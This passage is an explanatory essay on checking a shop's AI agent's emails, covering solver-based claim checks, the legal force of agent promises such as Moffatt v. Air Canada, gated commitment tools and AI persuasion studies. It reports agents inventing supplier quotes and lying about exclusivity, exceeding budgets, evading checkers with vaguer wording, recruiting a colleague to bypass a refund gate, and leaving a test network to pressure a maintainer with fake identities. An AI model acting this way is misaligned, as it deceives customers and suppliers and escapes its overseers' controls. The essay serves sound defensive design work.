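The second stage runs whenever the agent writes something. A language model translates the relevant facts and the agent's statements into the same variables. For the correct refusal, the fact is `days = 45` and the claims are `not refund_allowed` and `exchange_allowed`. For each claim, the solver then looks for a case in which the rules, the facts and the claim all hold, and for one in which the rules and the facts hold but the claim is false.

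| Can the claim be true? | Can the claim be false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the claim follows from the rules and facts |
| no | yes | the claim contradicts them |
| yes | yes | the rules and facts leave the claim open |
| no | no | the facts conflict with the rules |

With `days = 45`, the formulas rule out a refund because 45 is greater than 30, so the solver proves the refusal. It also proves the offer of an exchange, because 45 is less than 60. If the agent had written "You are entitled to a refund", the solver would have found a contradiction. These verdicts hold for every case that fits the formulas, and anyone can rerun the solver to confirm them.

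### The proof covers the translation

The solver's proof covers only the formulas, not the email itself. Like VeriGuard's policy functions, the solver depends on a model to interpret text and supply its input. Suppose the customer ordered 45 days ago but received the parcel 28 days ago. If the model enters the order's age as `days`, the solver will correctly derive from that value that the shop owes no refund, and the agent will refuse a refund that is due.

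The translation of the policy can fail in the same way. "Within 30 days of delivery" could include or exclude the thirtieth day, and "delivery" could mean the day the courier left the parcel with a neighbour. Someone at the shop can settle these questions once, when reviewing the rules, but nobody reviews the translation of each new email.

Bayless and colleagues reduce this risk by translating the text several times and checking whether the resulting formulas are logically equivalent. If they aren't, the text is ambiguous or a model has made a mistake. Agreement is weaker evidence that the formula is right, because every translation could make the same mistake, such as confusing the order date with the delivery date.

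The paper reports soundness above 99% on its own benchmarks, which test whether statements follow from written policies. This means that the system almost never declares an invalid statement valid. The figure doesn't count correct statements that the system fails to confirm, so a checker that confirmed nothing would have perfect soundness. Amazon advertises its product with "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is a best case. Both figures come from the company that sells the checks, and neither covers customer emails in which the model has to pick the right date from an order record.

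Other research confirms that translation is the difficult part. *CPUNeSy* calls one-shot translation brittle and lists several systems that validate and repair their formulas. Quansah and Bonnah (2026) explain in *NeuroNL2LTL* that template translation is reliable but covers few kinds of sentence, while neural translation handles ordinary language but doesn't guarantee correctness. Their system first turns a sentence into an intermediate form, then uses a fixed procedure to translate that form into logic while preserving its structure. During training, the model receives rewards for correct output based on formal verification. The fixed procedure makes the second step dependable, but the first still relies on a learned model to read the English sentence.

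Their target language, linear temporal logic, can express rules about the order of events, and one of these suits the shop well:

`(not confirmation) W refund`

The `W` stands for "weak until". The rule forbids the agent from sending a confirmation before a refund has succeeded, and it also holds if neither ever happens. A gate can check whether the refund call succeeded, but whether an email counts as a confirmation again depends on its wording.

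### The false report and the slanted email

The two methods give different results on the shop's emails. In the table, the solver has the refund and exchange rules, a rule that the shop pays postage on exchanges, and the fact that the order arrived 45 days ago.

| Sentence | Claim checking | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| "Your refund has been issued." | contradicted by the payment system | open |
| "The money should reach your card within a few days." | unknown | open |
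| "You can still exchange your order." | supported by the order date and policy | follows |
| "We pay the postage!" | supported by the policy | follows |
| "Only a few are left in stock." | supported, if the shop has defined "a few" | open |
| "I would pick a replacement today." | states no fact | states no fact |

Claim checking catches the false report with a single query. The solver leaves it open, because a rule about who may have a refund does not determine whether the shop has paid one. The developer could add a rule that the shop issues refunds only when the policy allows them:

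`refund_issued → refund_allowed`

The solver would now find a contradiction on day 45, and the gate would block the email. But if a manager had made an exception and paid the refund, the gate would block a true statement. If the order were only 20 days old, the policy would allow a refund, and the solver could again neither prove nor disprove the false report. The rule describes what the shop should do, so to check a statement about what the shop has done, the solver needs the payment record, and a simple comparison with that record is enough.

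Every factual claim in the slanted email passes both checks. Neither check detects that the email never answers the customer's question, because both examine only the sentences it contains.

A developer can catch some omissions with a list of required statements. For example, if a customer asks for a refund, the reply must state whether the shop will give one and which other options remain. The checker then looks for those statements and also tests the statements the reply makes. The slanted email fails because it never refuses the refund, and the refusal that leaves out the exchange fails too. This works because the shop knows in advance what a customer needs to hear about a refund, but there is no list for a question the developer did not foresee. The list also doesn't remove the push to decide today, since the agent could put the refusal in the first line and keep the rest of the email.

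Implicatures are harder to check. One approach is to ask a model what the customer would conclude from the email, then check that conclusion as if the agent had written it. On day 20, the sentence about exchanges would yield "No refund is available", which the order date and the policy contradict. The solver could prove the contradiction, but only after a model had correctly guessed what the customer would infer. A customer who already knows the policy would not conclude this, and a hurried one might draw several other conclusions, so the approach can find some misleading emails but cannot show that an email misleads nobody.

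### "Another supplier quoted less"

Suppose the shop's agent also buys stock and writes to a wholesaler, "Another supplier quoted less." The checker searches the inbox and finds no such quote. The missing quote contradicts the claim only if the records are complete; otherwise, whether the claim is true remains unknown.

In logic, a statement missing from a database counts as false under the closed-world assumption and as unknown under the open-world assumption. An airline can treat its list of flights as closed, because a flight that isn't on the list doesn't exist. The Vending-Bench simulation is nearly closed too, since models deal with suppliers by email and Andon Labs has the logs, so the company could establish that some quotes were invented. The open-world assumption fits a real shop's inbox, because the owner may have heard a price on the phone or at a trade fair, and the agent may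 know of it from a note that names no source.

Vague statements are even harder to check. Opus 5.5 gave a price for sodas, which an invoice could contradict. Fable 5's "a competing distributor quoting lower" names no distributor, product or price, so even a complete set of invoices might not settle it. The solver can't settle it either, because without a value for `other_quote` it finds cases where the claim `other_quote < this_quote` is true and cases where it is false.

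Andon Labs also counts a statement as a lie only when there is positive evidence, either a true figure in the context window or reasoning that shows the agent made the statement up. Its reports may therefore miss some lies, and a shop that blocks only contradicted claims will miss the same kind of statement.

The shop could instead block every unknown claim, in line with Grice's standard that cooperative speakers don't assert things without adequate evidence, but this would stop many honest emails, especially those with several claims. If each claim has a 10% chance of being unknown, independently of the others, an email with six claims passes with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The shop would block nearly half of these emails even if every claim in them were true. The blocked claims would include estimates of when a refund will arrive, the courier's explanation for a delay and references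 to something a colleague promised by phone. If the agent is told why an email was blocked and may try again, it could also learn to replace the claim with something vaguer, such as "We have had more attractive offers", which the checker might not recognise as a claim.

The shop can use a narrower, much less burdensome rule that requires a record for only a few kinds of claim and lets other unknown claims through. The agent may mention a competing quote only if the quote is on file with the supplier's name, the product, the quantity and the date, and it may confirm a refund only if the payment system lists one. An owner who hears a lower price on the phone has to write it down before the agent can use it, but that is a small amount of work to stop invented quotes. The rule would still allow a real quote that misleads, such as a low price another supplier offered for ten times the quantity.

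## Messages that commit the principal

Claim checking does not cover promises, but the shop should still be concerned about "We will refund you in full" because the customer may be able to hold the shop to it. The law on this varies by country, although courts in the United States, Canada and England share the main ideas.

### What words can do on their own

Some messages change what the sender and the reader owe each other, even if the agent moves no money and calls no tool except the one that sends text.

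| Legal act | What the shop's agent might write | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | "We can sell you 40 lamps at $15 each." | The customer creates a contract by saying yes |
| Acceptance | "Agreed, we will take 500 units at $2." | The shop has to buy the units |
| Promise | "We will refund you in full." | The customer may be able to demand the money |
| Waiver | "Don't worry about the 60-day limit." | The shop may lose the right to refuse a late exchange |
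| Admission | "The lamp was faulty when we shipped it." | The customer can use the sentence as evidence |

A promise is the least certain of these. In common-law countries a bare promise usually creates no contract, because the other side has to give something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The customer on day 45 has given nothing new for the refund. If the agent offers the refund on condition that the customer drops a dispute with the card company, and the customer drops it, the customer has given something in return. American courts can also enforce a promise without an exchange if someone reasonably relied on it and was worse off as a result, for example by paying to ship a heavy order back.

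An admission makes an existing claim easier to prove but creates no new obligation. A court can use it as evidence even if the agent had no power to make promises.

A lie can also commit the principal. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 lied to a supplier that it was ordering only from them, and a real supplier might have sued for breach of contract over that claim.

### Authority and misrepresentation

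Actual authority is the power the principal has given the agent. The shop's policy excludes refunds after 30 days, so its agent has no actual authority to promise one on day 45. Apparent authority is the power the principal has led the reader to reasonably believe the agent has. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that a business creates such a belief when it gives a chatbot its branding and an official customer-service role. The customer cannot see the prompt and cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. The law firm Shumaker, in *9 Insidious Ways that AI Agents Increase Your Risk*, likewise warns that internal instructions may not protect a company whose agent looks authorised to outsiders.

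Hinojosa describes a customer who spent an hour talking a small British firm's chatbot into a discount and then into raising it to 80%. The chatbot produced a coupon code, and the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The ordering system did not accept the code, so the customer paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. The account comes from a Reddit post, so it is only an illustration of where apparent authority gets weaker. A customer who has to work on a chatbot for an hour has much more reason to doubt that the firm would agree to the result than one who asks for a refund once and gets a yes.

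Someone who lost money by relying on a false statement can also sue for negligent misrepresentation if the speaker made the statement carelessly. This claim requires no contract or promise.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a well-known decision about a chatbot's statements, rests on negligent misrepresentation. It came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

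Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the lower rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline does not consider requests after the trip. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the normal price and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that its reply had linked to the correct page.

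Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Hinojosa attributes the separate-entity claim to the airline, but the wording is the tribunal's paraphrase of the airline's argument. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

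Moffatt had to prove five things, and the tribunal accepted all of them:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading.
3. The airline had been negligent, since it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Air Canada could not say why customers should trust one part of its website over another, or why they should have to check one against the other.
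5. The reliance cost Moffatt money.

The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made an offer or that the airline had broken a promise. Contract came up only as a defence, when Air Canada referred to terms in its tariff. The airline did not file the relevant pages, so the tribunal held that it had not proven the defence. The decision therefore leaves open whether a well-drafted term would have protected the airline if it had been put in evidence.

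The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what it calculated Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. (It made two addition errors in totaling the separate flights; without them, the difference would be $670.88.) Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The award left Moffatt in roughly the same position as if the airline had promised the bereavement fare and honored it, although the claim did not depend on a promise.

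The decision is a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that it does not come from a court, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal decided on documents alone, Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked. The reasoning is still easy to apply to the shop. If the shop's agent writes "You have 60 days to ask for a refund", the agent has promised nothing, but a customer who waits until day 50 because of that sentence could bring the same kind of claim.

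### A signature that the mail program adds

Some contracts, such as those to sell land under English law, require a signed document, which might seem to protect a principal whose agent only writes emails. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), the County Court at Manchester considered whether an email footer is enough to meet that requirement.

In the case described in Browne Jacobson's *Neocleous and another v Rees [2019] EWHC 2462 (Ch)* (2019), a judge held that an automatic email footer was a signature, which made an agreement to transfer land enforceable. Solicitors for two landowners had settled a dispute over a right of way in a chain of emails, agreeing that one of them, Rees, would transfer a small piece of land beside Lake Windermere. Rees's solicitor had not typed his name under the decisive email, but his mail program had added it with his job title and contact details. The judge knew of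 no reported case on the point.

The test was whether the solicitor had applied the name to authenticate the email. Stewart and Gallagher explain that the solicitor had typed "Many thanks" at the end, which suggested he was relying on the footer to supply his name. They add that a county court judgment does not bind other courts.

A person wrote that email, so the case does not decide what happens when an agent writes one. An agent's "Many thanks" is poor evidence of anyone's intention. But the shop set up the footer on every email its agent sends, and one could argue that the shop meant the footer to authenticate those emails. Simmons & Simmons' *Automatically generated email signature creates a valid contract* suggests putting the words "Subject to Contract" in the title of an email where a dispute might arise. Lawyers use the phrase to tell the other side that neither side is bound until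 both have entered into a formal contract.

### Laws on automated contracts

Legislators dealt with contracts made by software long before language models. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14 of the act, which the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* reproduces as state law, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract, and ordinary contract law determines the terms. The shop therefore can't escape a contract just because no employee read the agent's email.

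The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool. In their view, the intention a contract needs comes from how a person programs and uses the machine. They were thinking of programs that follow preset rules, such as a computer that orders parts when stock runs low. But they also foresaw software that learns, and they expected courts to adapt the definition to it.

On this view, the shop can't defend itself by saying that no human wrote the email. The agent's "authority" is a slightly misleading term, because a tool has no authority to exceed. The email therefore counts as the shop's own, and the court asks what a reasonable reader would take it to mean. Hinojosa reaches a similar result through apparent authority, without treating the chatbot as a legal person. In practice, the two approaches differ in how the shop would defend itself. It could argue that the customer had no good reason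 to think the agent could grant refunds, or that the email was a mistake.

Section 10 of the Act has a rule on mistakes, but it protects the customer. Someone who orders ten lamps instead of one from a shop's agent can undo the order if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. To do so, they must report the error promptly, deal with the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. A contract cannot exclude this right. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, suggest that section 10 also lets users reverse purchases that their own shopping agents got wrong. However, its wording covers only errors that an individual makes while dealing with another person's agent. When the agent itself makes the error, the general law of mistake usually applies.

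Stern and Greenwood describe that law as set out in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential American summary of contract law. When only one party was mistaken, that party can get out of the contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, materially disadvantaged them, and was not a risk they bore. The other party must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcement must be unconscionable. The firm with the 80% discount could make a fair case that its customer had reason to know, but the shop could hardly argue this about a customer who was politely promised $120. A court might also well decide that a business using an agent bears the risk of the agent's errors.

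The UN's commission on international trade law adopted a more recent text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024 and later published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law is written for countries to copy into their own law and has no legal force until a country enacts it. Unlike the American drafters, the commission had AI in mind, and its definition of an automated system includes systems whose output is unpredictable.

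Under Article 5, a contract cannot be challenged solely because no person reviewed the system's actions. Article 7 covers how an action is attributed to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, they follow it. Otherwise the action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. The guide stresses that attribution identifies the person behind an output and leaves liability to other law.

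Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives the principal a limited way to disown an output. The other party cannot rely on the action if two conditions hold:

- the principal could not reasonably have expected it
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the principal did not expect it.

The second condition also favours the firm with the 80% discount, but it helps the shop little, because the shop's customer has no reason to think that a promised refund would surprise anyone.

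*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms that companies could put in their contracts, but the European Law Institute had not approved the draft of May 2026.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on July 21, 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it is pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill would let consumers appoint agents to shop, post and manage accounts for them on covered platforms, and would impose duties of care and loyalty on those agents. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) said of an earlier draft that agents would have to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle when an agent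 can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation. The bill is also about agents that work for consumers, so it would do little about promises made by a shop's own agent.

### Letting only a structured call commit

Since a gate cannot reliably recognise a promise in free text, a developer can try to take the power to make promises away from free text. The agent gets a separate tool for commitments, and every message tells the reader that only this tool's output counts. For refunds, it could work as follows:

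1. The agent calls `commit_refund(order_id, amount)`, whose arguments the gate can read exactly.
2. The gate looks up the order and allows the call only if all of these conditions hold:

   `days ≤ 30`

   `amount ≤ paid − already_refunded`

   `committed_today + amount ≤ daily_limit`

3. If the call passes, the shop's software records the commitment and sends the customer a confirmation with an amount and a reference number, in wording fixed in advance.
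4. The mail system puts a notice at the top of every email that the agent writes: "This assistant cannot promise refunds. We owe you a refund only if you have a confirmation with a reference number."

The shop can send requests outside these conditions to an employee for sign-off.

The limits belong in the gate because agents do not reliably follow limits set in a prompt. *Agentic commerce*, from the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports a test in which agents buying a phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget 10% of the time, and nearly 20% of the time when the budget was in the middle range. The agents also often revealed the user's private budget limit to the seller, despite instructions not to. A gate on the payment call would have stopped the overspending but not the disclosure, because the agents revealed the limit in conversation.

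A total limit matters as well as a limit on each refund, because an agent that repeats one mistake can make many small commitments. If `daily_limit` is $2,000, the agent cannot commit the shop to more than $2,000 a day through the tool, whatever anyone writes to it.

Suppose the customer on day 45 asks for a refund and the agent calls `commit_refund` for $120. The gate denies the call because 45 is over the limit of 30, so the customer gets no confirmation or reference number. The agent can still write "We will refund you in full" in an email, and the gate will let it through, as in the tablet case. If the agent sends 400 emails a day and makes such a promise in one out of 200, the shop makes two unrecorded promises a day that don't count toward the daily limit. The shop has to rely on the notice to keep those promises from binding it.

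The remedy helps more when a refund is due. On day 20 the call passes, so the agent doesn't need to promise anything. It can instead report, "We have approved a refund of $120, reference R-1042", which claim checking can confirm against the record. Stating the amount also removes ambiguities in "in full", such as whether the refund includes the original postage.

The tool call only helps with acts that the developer can express as arguments. An offer, an acceptance or an extended deadline can have its own tool, with a price, a quantity or a date. This doesn't work for admissions, because a sentence admitting that a lamp was faulty is evidence whether or not the shop meant to commit itself. The remedy would also have failed in Moffatt, where the chatbot described a refund procedure wrongly rather than promising a refund itself. A notice that the chatbot could not commit the airline would not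 have corrected that description, but comparing the reply with the airline's bereavement page would have exposed the error.

### What the reader may reasonably believe

A court need not accept the shop's distinction between text and structured calls. It asks what the customer could reasonably believe, and the customer has an email from the shop's official address that makes a plain promise. Air Canada's chatbot misstated a rule in a message that linked to the correct version, and the tribunal still saw no reason why the customer should have checked. Hinojosa extends this reasoning to disclaimers in general. The business chooses to use the chatbot, sets its procedures and can monitor it, while the customer can only read what it writes. If a standard disclaimer could cancel the chatbot's promises, she argues, companies would save on staff and leave customers to bear the cost of errors.

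But a notice can change what a reader can reasonably believe. Apparent authority arises from what the principal leads the reader to think, so a clear statement from the principal that the assistant cannot grant refunds counts against it. "Subject to contract" works in a similar way. Under Article 8 of the Model Law, a customer who has read the notice also has more reason to know that the shop did not expect its agent to promise a refund. But the shop could then find the other condition harder to meet, since a customer may argue that a business which warns about stray promises expects some.

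The link in Moffatt led to more information about bereavement travel, but nothing in the quoted reply told the reader to distrust the reply itself. The tribunal did not have to consider a chatbot that stated its own limits, so its decision does not confirm or refute the argument for a notice.

How much a notice helps will depend on its details. It has to come early, ideally before the agent's first reply, because a customer who learns of it only after shipping the order back has already relied on the promise. A sentence about refunds and reference numbers is clearer than a general warning that the assistant may make mistakes. It is also fairer, because customers can still trust what the agent tells them about delivery dates and can get a binding answer through the tool. The shop also has to follow its own rule. If its staff routinely honour the agent's informal promises, customers will learn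 to disregard the notice, and courts may take past practice into account.

Even a good notice may not protect the shop if the agent directly contradicts it. An email might open with a notice that the assistant cannot promise a refund, then promise one in the next line. The agent might even write, "I have checked with my manager, so you can ignore the notice above." Under the rules of apparent authority, an agent cannot normally create its own authority by claiming to have it. But if the agent is a tool and the email is the shop's own, the shop has made two conflicting statements, and a court could well choose the more specific one or the one that favours the customer.

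Businesses that deal with each other regularly can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on a procedure beforehand. A shop and its wholesaler could sign a contract under which only a numbered purchase order counts as an order and emails between their agents count as discussion. The Model Law encourages such agreements, within the limits of mandatory law, and under its Article 7 an agreed attribution procedure overrides the default rule. A notice that a consumer first sees in an email is much weaker than a term both sides have signed.

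### Signed payment authorisations

Payment companies are building similar structured records for agents that shop. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The agent's provider has the instruction, the retailer has an order from the user's account, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

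Part of the problem is that permission to use an account can be much broader than permission for one task. The user may have approved the application weeks ago, and the retailer sees a valid access token, the data that software presents to prove it may use an account. But the instruction not to buy stays with the agent's provider. Luitel proposes that the provider turn the instruction into limits that other systems can enforce, show them to the user for approval, and sign them digitally so that anyone can detect a later change. The retailer would compare the purchase with the signed limits at checkout and block it. Every company would also record the same task reference, so that investigators could match the companies' records.

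According to Luitel, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates records that can show which limits the user approved and what information each participant received. The protocol does not determine who bears the loss from a disputed purchase, how long each company must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later. S. 5051 would generally require consumers' agents to keep real-time records of their actions, but Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence from the user's request to the final outcome across all the companies involved.

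A signed authorisation is good evidence of what the user allowed the agent to spend, but it is less useful when the agent commits the user in writing. If the agent emails a seller, "My client will take the shirt at $28, please set one aside", the seller may have an acceptance before the agent makes any payment call. The authorisation would show that the user had not approved a purchase, but the seller would have seen only the email.

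## Messages that persuade or pressure the reader

An agent can steer a reader without lying or promising anything. Every sentence in the slanted email is true, and the email offers only an exchange with free postage, which the shop's policy already grants. If the email wrongs the customer, it does so by how it steers them towards the exchange.

### Informing, persuading, manipulating and coercing

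An agent informs a customer when it states facts and leaves the choice open: "You can exchange your order until day 60." It persuades when it gives reasons that the customer can weigh: "An exchange would get you a working lamp by Friday." It coerces when it makes the consequences of one option so bad that a reasonable person couldn't be expected to choose that option: "If you dispute this charge, we will send a debt collector."

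Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason would, taken literally, cover hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine them, but hardly any email. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum use a milder definition, influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The shop's customer can see that the email urges them to order today but not that the agent wrote it to keep a sale, and for some philosophers a hidden intention is enough. But people also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and those happen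 in the open. A definition that included every influence other than reasons would be too broad, because it would count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account of manipulation the most influential one, but rejects it. On this account, a manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty mental state. In the philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 version, this can be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something that matters little for the choice. The slanted email fits the part about attention, because the customer asked about a refund but reads about postage and stock. The line "Only a few are left in stock" may also create unwarranted urgency, depending on the shop's deliveries. The customer has good reason to hurry if the last lamp will sell tomorrow but none if two hundred more arrive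 on Thursday, even though the line is true in both cases.

Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whether the belief or emotion a manipulator induces must actually be faulty or the manipulator must regard it as faulty. The factual version is easier for a checker to apply, because the shop has its delivery schedule on file but no record of what the agent thinks of its own reasons.

Under the pressure account, a manipulator penalizes refusal or makes it awkward, but stops short of coercion. In one early example, a doctor lets a patient see that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The slanted email warns that the stock may run out, but the agent wouldn't be causing the shortage, so one such email barely counts as pressure, though ten in a week would. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation, and several accept a definition of manipulation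 as trickery or pressure. That definition covers more cases but doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that people can be manipulated even into doing what they have reason to do, if the manipulator gets them to do it for the wrong reason. On this view, the email can be manipulative even though the exchange is all the shop owes on day 45, and so the best option available to the customer. The customer should choose the exchange because no refund is due, and the email leaves that out.

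Some slant may be unavoidable, since every email has to put something first, but that doesn't justify slanting one deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice. Its example is a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another but still aren't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

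These accounts all define manipulation by something outside the text, such as what the customer notices, which feelings the facts warrant, the consequences of refusing, or what the sender intends. A gate therefore can't detect manipulation by applying a fixed rule to the message body, although a second model may recognise common tactics. Intention is especially hard to judge with agents, because an agent rewarded for kept sales may learn to hurry customers without anyone at the company meaning to trick them.

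### How strongly AI systems persuade

Researchers have mostly measured AI's persuasiveness on political opinions. The largest comparison with skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 paid online participants. Most of the team were at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

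In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for a median of 14 minutes with a person or a model that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something neutral. The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group.

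| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It helped a little. Before coaching, they had trailed by 6.0 points, on the estimate comparable with the coached figure. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments reliably beat the models' average.

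In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the models' lead to volume. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered within a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims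 accounted for 75%. These are correlations between group averages, and the researchers can't say why more claims persuade better.

Participants' sense that their partner had made things up also had almost no relation to the share of false claims in the conversation. Readers therefore seem unlikely to catch an agent's errors, which strengthens the case for checking its claims against records before a message is sent.

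An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes one model more persuasive than another by having 76,977 people discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

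Further training could make models more persuasive. In the most successful method, the researchers trained a separate model on past conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The system then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that where such methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. Similarly, a shop that selects its agent's emails by how many sales they save could unintentionally make those emails less accurate.

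### From political chat to work email

In the condition of the 2025 study closest to a single email, participants read a 200-word message and had no conversation. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41%) with one model and 3.6 points (52%) with another. This implies that the messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points, which is still a large effect for their length.

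Other features of email should weaken the effect. An agent gains nothing by answering within a second if the customer opens the message in the evening. It can still write at length, but customers skim and, unlike the participants, aren't paid to read for 14 minutes. (The researchers limited the models' length and speed together, so their results don't show which limit mattered.) Participants risked at most a £1 bonus, while the shop's customer has $120 at stake and knows what the shop would prefer. The AI's lead was also smaller among people who already knew the issue well (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). Much work email is between coworkers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were all strangers to the participants, so the lead may not extend to persuaders whom the reader already knows and trusts.

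The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. Such fading does little to help the shop's customers, because they accept an exchange soon after reading the email and can't undo it if they change their minds months later. Small effects also add up across customers. If slanted wording leads three in a hundred customers to give up a refund they are owed, an agent that handles 100 such requests a day will deprive customers of about a thousand refunds a year.

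The experiments show that current models can persuade people in writing better than skilled humans can, at least when instructed to. They didn't measure this effect in refund emails, but the shop could do so by sending a plain, fixed reply to half of the customers who are entitled to a refund, letting the agent write to the other half, and comparing how many in each half accept an exchange instead.

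### Asking a person to do what the agent may not

An agent can also get around its gate by persuading a person to act for it. Suppose the gate denies the refund call on day 45 and the agent writes to a colleague in accounts: "Please refund this order today. The customer has waited long enough." The gate lets the email through because the address is on the permitted list and the text contains no false statement of fact. The colleague, who has permission to issue refunds, then issues this one. Security engineers call a program that uses its permissions for someone who lacks them a confused deputy. In this case the deputy is a person whose actions the gate doesn't check.

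The shop can't just ban such emails, because developers usually want an agent that is blocked by a gate to hand the case to a human, and an honest handover has the same envelope as an attempt to get round the rule. A better remedy is to check the colleague's action in the refund software. If the software also applies `days ≤ 30` to employees and prompts them to record a reason for any exception, the wording of the agent's email matters less. But this only works for people who use the principal's own software.

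AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes agents that wrote to outsiders. AISI was testing agents' hacking skills by having them look for protected data on a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

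In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Anyone could read the project's code and propose changes, but only its maintainers could approve them. The agent invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its change, but the maintainer refused.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, which is not how the public gets these models. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its limits. The agents had no instructions either to deceive people or to avoid doing so. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world, and it has found no resulting harm. The incident is evidence that a current model can deceive people when a task is hard, but it does not show how often one would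 do so in ordinary work.

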